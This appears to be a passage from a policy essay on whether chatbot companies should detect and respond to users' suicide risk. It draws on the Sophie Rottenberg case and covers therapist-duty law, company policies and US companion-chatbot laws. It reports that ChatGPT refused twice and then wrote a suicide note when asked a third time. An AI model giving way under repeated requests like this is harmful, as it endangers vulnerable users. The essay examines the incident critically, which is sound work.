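### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, which strongly supports the first premise. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says that Rottenberg's human therapist had no idea she was suicidal, and that neither her parents nor her best friend knew how much she was suffering. The friend found nearly 1,800 pages of chats on Rottenberg's laptop months after her death.

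Rottenberg was not isolated. She was living with her parents, her father is a depression researcher, and she was seeing doctors as well as the therapist. Yet only her chats contained a full account of her state of mind. In *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) suggest that a chatbot may be some people's main or only confidant.

Reiley has also written that her daughter, two months before dying, told her parents she was suicidal, but described the crisis as temporary and told them not to worry. They didn't know the full extent of it, which is arguably what they most needed to know.

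A more basic objection is that nobody at OpenAI may have known any of this, since chats can sit on its servers unread. If a duty to act arises only once someone notices the danger, a company can avoid the duty by never looking. Supporters of the argument therefore need to show that the company also has a duty to look, which is much more demanding. Few people would want an email provider to search all their most private messages for signs of suicide. But an email provider only delivers messages, whereas ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's and gave her advice about her mental health, which seems a good reason to expect more of a chatbot company.

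The case is weaker support for monitoring across conversations, because Rottenberg mentioned her suicidal thoughts openly, and a detector that judged one conversation at a time could have flagged them. She also asked ChatGPT three times to write a suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote one. If she made these requests in separate chats, a record of the first two might have prevented the third reply, but if they were all in one chat, ChatGPT already had the information it needed.

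Rottenberg might also have written less if she had expected an alert. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*, her prompt told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents. If Reiley is right, ChatGPT helped keep the information from people who could have used it, and OpenAI bears more responsibility than a company that only stored it. But nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done without ChatGPT, or with a version that she knew might alert someone.

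### Telling who is in danger

The second premise is plausible if "in danger" means expressing suicidal thoughts or plans now. Software can recognise many such statements, and the flag counts alleged in the Raine lawsuit suggest that OpenAI's software did so hundreds of times for one user. But if the premise means that the company can tell who will die by suicide, it is false. By the earlier estimate, at most one in 880 ChatGPT users who express suicidal plans dies by suicide in the same week.

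Clinicians can't reliably predict suicide either. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

A duty to act doesn't require certainty, however. A lifeguard should check on a swimmer who seems to be struggling, even if most such swimmers turn out to be fine. Likewise, a chatbot should ask a user who seems to be planning suicide whether they are safe. But a lifeguard couldn't keep dragging every swimmer who might be struggling out of the water. A company that predicts risk poorly therefore still has reason to respond to a flag, but is limited in how forcefully it may act.

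The case for a duty to monitor across conversations also depends on whether a user's history makes danger noticeably easier to recognise. There is little published evidence that it does, and no study has tested this against what later happened to chatbot users.

### Whether acting would help

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs to reach a person trained in assessing that risk. She would like such a person to be able to join the chat. Clinicians call this kind of direct introduction a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which adolescents with depression or anxiety were more likely to engage with mental health services after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. The study doesn't show that warm handoffs prevent suicide.

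ChatGPT gave Rottenberg a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist and calling the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she called. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it was in bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the chats for NPR, would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first, including what they had been like that day and what happened just before they started. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. A chatbot could do all of this without storing a risk record or alerting anyone, so these criticisms mainly support a duty to reply well.

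Stronger responses can do harm. The study of involuntary admissions in Pennsylvania found that admission harmed patients in cases where doctors disagreed about it. Saltz and Leibowicz also heard that some people avoid helplines because they fear the helpline will send the emergency services, which is known as "active rescue". This fear is particularly reasonable for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Wilcox worries that if a user is asked to choose a trusted contact and that person refuses, the refusal could add to the user's distress. He also points out that users can avoid the feature by opening another account.

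A company may also fail to respond as it has promised. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October on an assessment that found such a failure.

It is also hard for a company to find out whether acting helped. OpenAI doesn't monitor users' conversations with crisis lines, and crisis line staff can't see users' accounts. This is right for privacy, but it means the company doesn't learn what happened after it recommended a helpline. It could still run trials with volunteers, and if it has a duty to act, it presumably also has some duty to check that its actions work.

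### The cost to everyone else

The fourth premise is easy to defend for mild responses such as a helpline banner, because ChatGPT has to process every message anyway and the banner irritates most people only briefly. The premise is much harder to defend for a lasting record of each user's apparent mental health, because the record would include false positives, someone could steal or sell it, and people might stop confiding in ChatGPT.

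The company wouldn't bear most of these burdens itself. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a duty to rescue, a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even though this will ruin the passer-by's own clothes. A company that monitors everyone is more like a passer-by who ruins other people's clothes without asking. That can still be justified when a life is at stake and the damage is small, but it needs a stronger argument than ruining one's own clothes does.

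The third and fourth premises are also hard to satisfy together. Bringing in another person may help someone in serious danger the most, but it also does the most harm when the flag is wrong. A helpline banner does very little harm but may not help much. The argument therefore works only if a single response satisfies both premises. A careful reply to an open statement about suicide probably does, but routinely monitoring everyone's history and then alerting relatives or the police almost certainly doesn't.

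Consent would solve part of the problem, since users who ask for monitoring accept its drawbacks. But Rottenberg had asked her chatbot for privacy and might well have declined monitoring. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have told her parents has to defend overriding the wishes of an adult, and of many other adults who would turn out not to be in danger.

### The therapist's duty after Tarasoff

Therapists sometimes have to override a patient's wishes. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger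 of violence to someone else, or should determine this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

This supports a duty to act on self-harm less than it may seem to, because it concerns danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who hadn't warned a patient's parents that she might die by suicide. The court gave more weight to confidentiality when the danger was only to the patient. Therapists still have to take reasonable care of suicidal patients, and a patient's family can sue for malpractice if they don't. That ordinary duty of care is a closer comparison for self-harm than Tarasoff, but it also fits a chatbot company badly:

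- **Relationship.** A therapist accepts someone as a patient and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the start. A chatbot user has only accepted terms of service. This difference shrinks when a chatbot plays a therapist. "Harry" introduced itself to Rottenberg as her personal therapist, although it did so because of a prompt that she had entered.
- **Assessment.** A therapist can ask follow-up questions, watch how the patient reacts and use a structured interview such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. A detector has only what the user chose to type. Reiley complains that ChatGPT never assessed her daughter's risk. A chatbot could ask more questions, but the Tarasoff rule also relies on a profession's standards for judging the answers, and chatbot companies have no agreed standards.
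- **Scale.** A therapist may have a few dozen patients and know them all. By the earlier estimate, about 1.8 million people express suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT each week. If a therapist is wrong about one patient in a hundred, that may mean one unnecessary phone call a year. The same error rate across ChatGPT's users would affect about 12 million people.

The number of users is another reason to think a company has some duty to act. A company with a billion users could help far more people than any therapist by slightly improving its replies, at a tiny cost per person. The comparison with therapists fails mainly for the judgement about whether to break an individual user's confidence.

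### What the companies do

OpenAI's policy on contacting the police takes much the same approach as the two court cases. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because ChatGPT conversations are so private. It doesn't seem to have publicly renewed or withdrawn this policy since. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) commits the company to notifying the police of imminent and credible risks to others. For self-harm, it mentions crisis resources, encouragement to contact other people or emergency help, and alerts to parents or a trusted contact, but not notifying the police.

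Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police as of February 2026. OpenAI's policy of not referring them therefore probably still holds, but users have to infer this from a post that is more than a year old. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but that report may not settle the question because its subject is violence prevention.

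For threats to others, OpenAI already does much of what a duty to act would require. Its automated systems look for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. When the systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange in context and considers any relevant "patterns of behavior over time". The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or pass it on for a fuller investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI may then contact the police even if the user hasn't named a target, a means or a time. It can also ban the user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

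OpenAI can't easily argue that reviewing an account's history is impossible. It could better argue that suicide risk differs morally from a threat to others, because a potential victim of violence can't protect themselves from a plan they don't know about, whereas a suicidal adult has an interest in deciding who knows about their suicidal thoughts. This argument is much weaker for a 14-year-old, which may be why parents with linked accounts can receive alerts about acute distress.

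The violence cases also show how public pressure can lower the threshold for reporting users to the police. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because the company had banned an account before an attack there but hadn't told the police, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports. The public hears about missed cases like this one but rarely about people who were wrongly reported. A company that responds only to its visible mistakes will probably report too many people, and the same could happen with self-harm.

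The other large companies have published less about what they do with risk over time. Saltz and Leibowicz summarised their policies as of February 2026:

- **Anthropic** limits Claude to adults and uses the classifier and crisis banner described earlier. It also runs automated audits to check that Claude doesn't simply agree with a user's hopeless thoughts, and it works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention.
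- **Google** redirects Gemini users to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, when a prompt has a high probability of concerning self-harm. In the September 2026 tests by Nepal and colleagues, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept replying, so the policy may have changed or may not cover every version.
- **Meta** mainly offers tools to developers who build on its Llama models. One of them, Llama Guard, has a category for suicide and self-harm, but developers decide whether to use it.

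None of these summaries describes monitoring for self-harm across chat sessions. Saltz and Leibowicz mention that some cases of imminent danger to the user may go to human reviewers, but they knew of no company that connected users directly to human support. They also warn that cutting off a conversation could do harm by abandoning someone in a crisis.

### What the law requires

California and New York have laws on "companion" chatbots, which can keep up something like a relationship with a user. California's definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general chatbot that people also confide in could plausibly count as a companion chatbot.

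| Law | Crisis protocol | Detection | Tracking a user over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Required, with details published online | Implied | Not required |
| New York, General Business Law § 1701 | Required | Required, with "reasonable efforts" | Not required |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bans a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. This requires detecting those thoughts, but a classifier that checks one message at a time would be enough. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

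From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports must not contain personal information. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the detector became more sensitive, or if the same people received more banners. Operators don't have to report false positives or missed cases.

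An earlier draft of the California law would have required operators to track how often suicidal ideation occurred and undergo regular third-party audits, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The final law contains neither requirement. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. The best-tested clinical methods are sets of questions for people to answer, so a strict reading might require a chatbot to ask those questions, while a looser reading might allow any classifier with a published accuracy figure.

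New York's law is more explicit about detection. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user", including a referral to crisis services. The law took effect in November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

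The wording would probably not cover the woman with the CV and the dog, who never expressed a suicidal thought. But Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm and hardly explains what is "reasonable". If more companies adopt something like OpenAI's safety summaries, a court might eventually decide that reasonable efforts include remembering what a user wrote last week. Companies could then have to track users even though no legislator had voted to require it.

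Neither law requires human review, an alert to a relative or a call to the police. They come closest to the mildest version of the duty argument, in which a company must recognise when a user openly mentions self-harm and offer help.

More laws may follow. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and has a separate category for harm detection and response. The tracker doesn't mark Michigan's SB 760, for example, as requiring harm detection. That bill, which it lists as having passed one chamber, would limit the collection or sharing of data.

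### Liability and privacy in New Jersey

A law can also encourage monitoring without mentioning it. New Jersey's bill A5607 would make chatbot companies liable for harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, supports the bill because it thinks the major companies won't voluntarily put users' safety ahead of profit. Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online surveillance, criticizes the bill in *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*, which EPIC links to from a page with the same title.

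The criticism in the headline has a sound basis. Suppose a company can lose a lawsuit for missing a suicidal user but pays nothing for wrongly flagging a thousand others. Its cheapest course is to lower the threshold, keep more history as evidence of its efforts, and alert someone whenever it is in doubt. The earlier threshold rule weighs the harm of a false flag against the benefit of a correct one, but this company would ignore most of that harm because other people bear it.

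That is a reason to design liability carefully, not to exempt companies from it. A law could hold a company responsible for what its chatbot writes, such as a farewell note, without making it responsible for every danger it might have found in a user's history. It could also penalise careless storage and needless alerts. EPIC's support for the bill suggests that concern for privacy and support for liability are compatible.

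### Partnership on AI's work on shared guidance

Courts and legislators would have an easier job if the field agreed on what a competent company does. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, is trying to build that agreement. In March 2026 it held a workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York for more than 50 people, including clinicians, researchers, AI company staff and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for this workshop.

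The participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to test their own systems against their own criteria. They wanted shared benchmarks, best practices for before, during and after a crisis, and better ways to connect users to human help. They also discussed a trusted third party that could hold sensitive chats and let researchers study them. This could allow fair comparisons of detectors, but it would create another large store of private conversations, so it would need strict limits on access and probably users' explicit consent.

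Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a follow-up from June 2026, sorts companies' current responses into six types. It acknowledges that no assessment predicts real-world suicide and self-harm well, and that laws in different places may conflict or lack supporting evidence. It also raises the problem of users who prefer talking to the AI over being referred to a human, as Rottenberg apparently did.

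Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist* describes plans for a permanent advisory group and three to five best practices on which there is already consensus. Providing crisis resources is an obvious candidate, since nearly all the large companies already do it. Consensus on monitoring across conversations will be much harder to reach. The primer leaves open whether an AI system should break a user's confidentiality in an emergency, as a clinician may have to, and how much data companies should share to assess risk.
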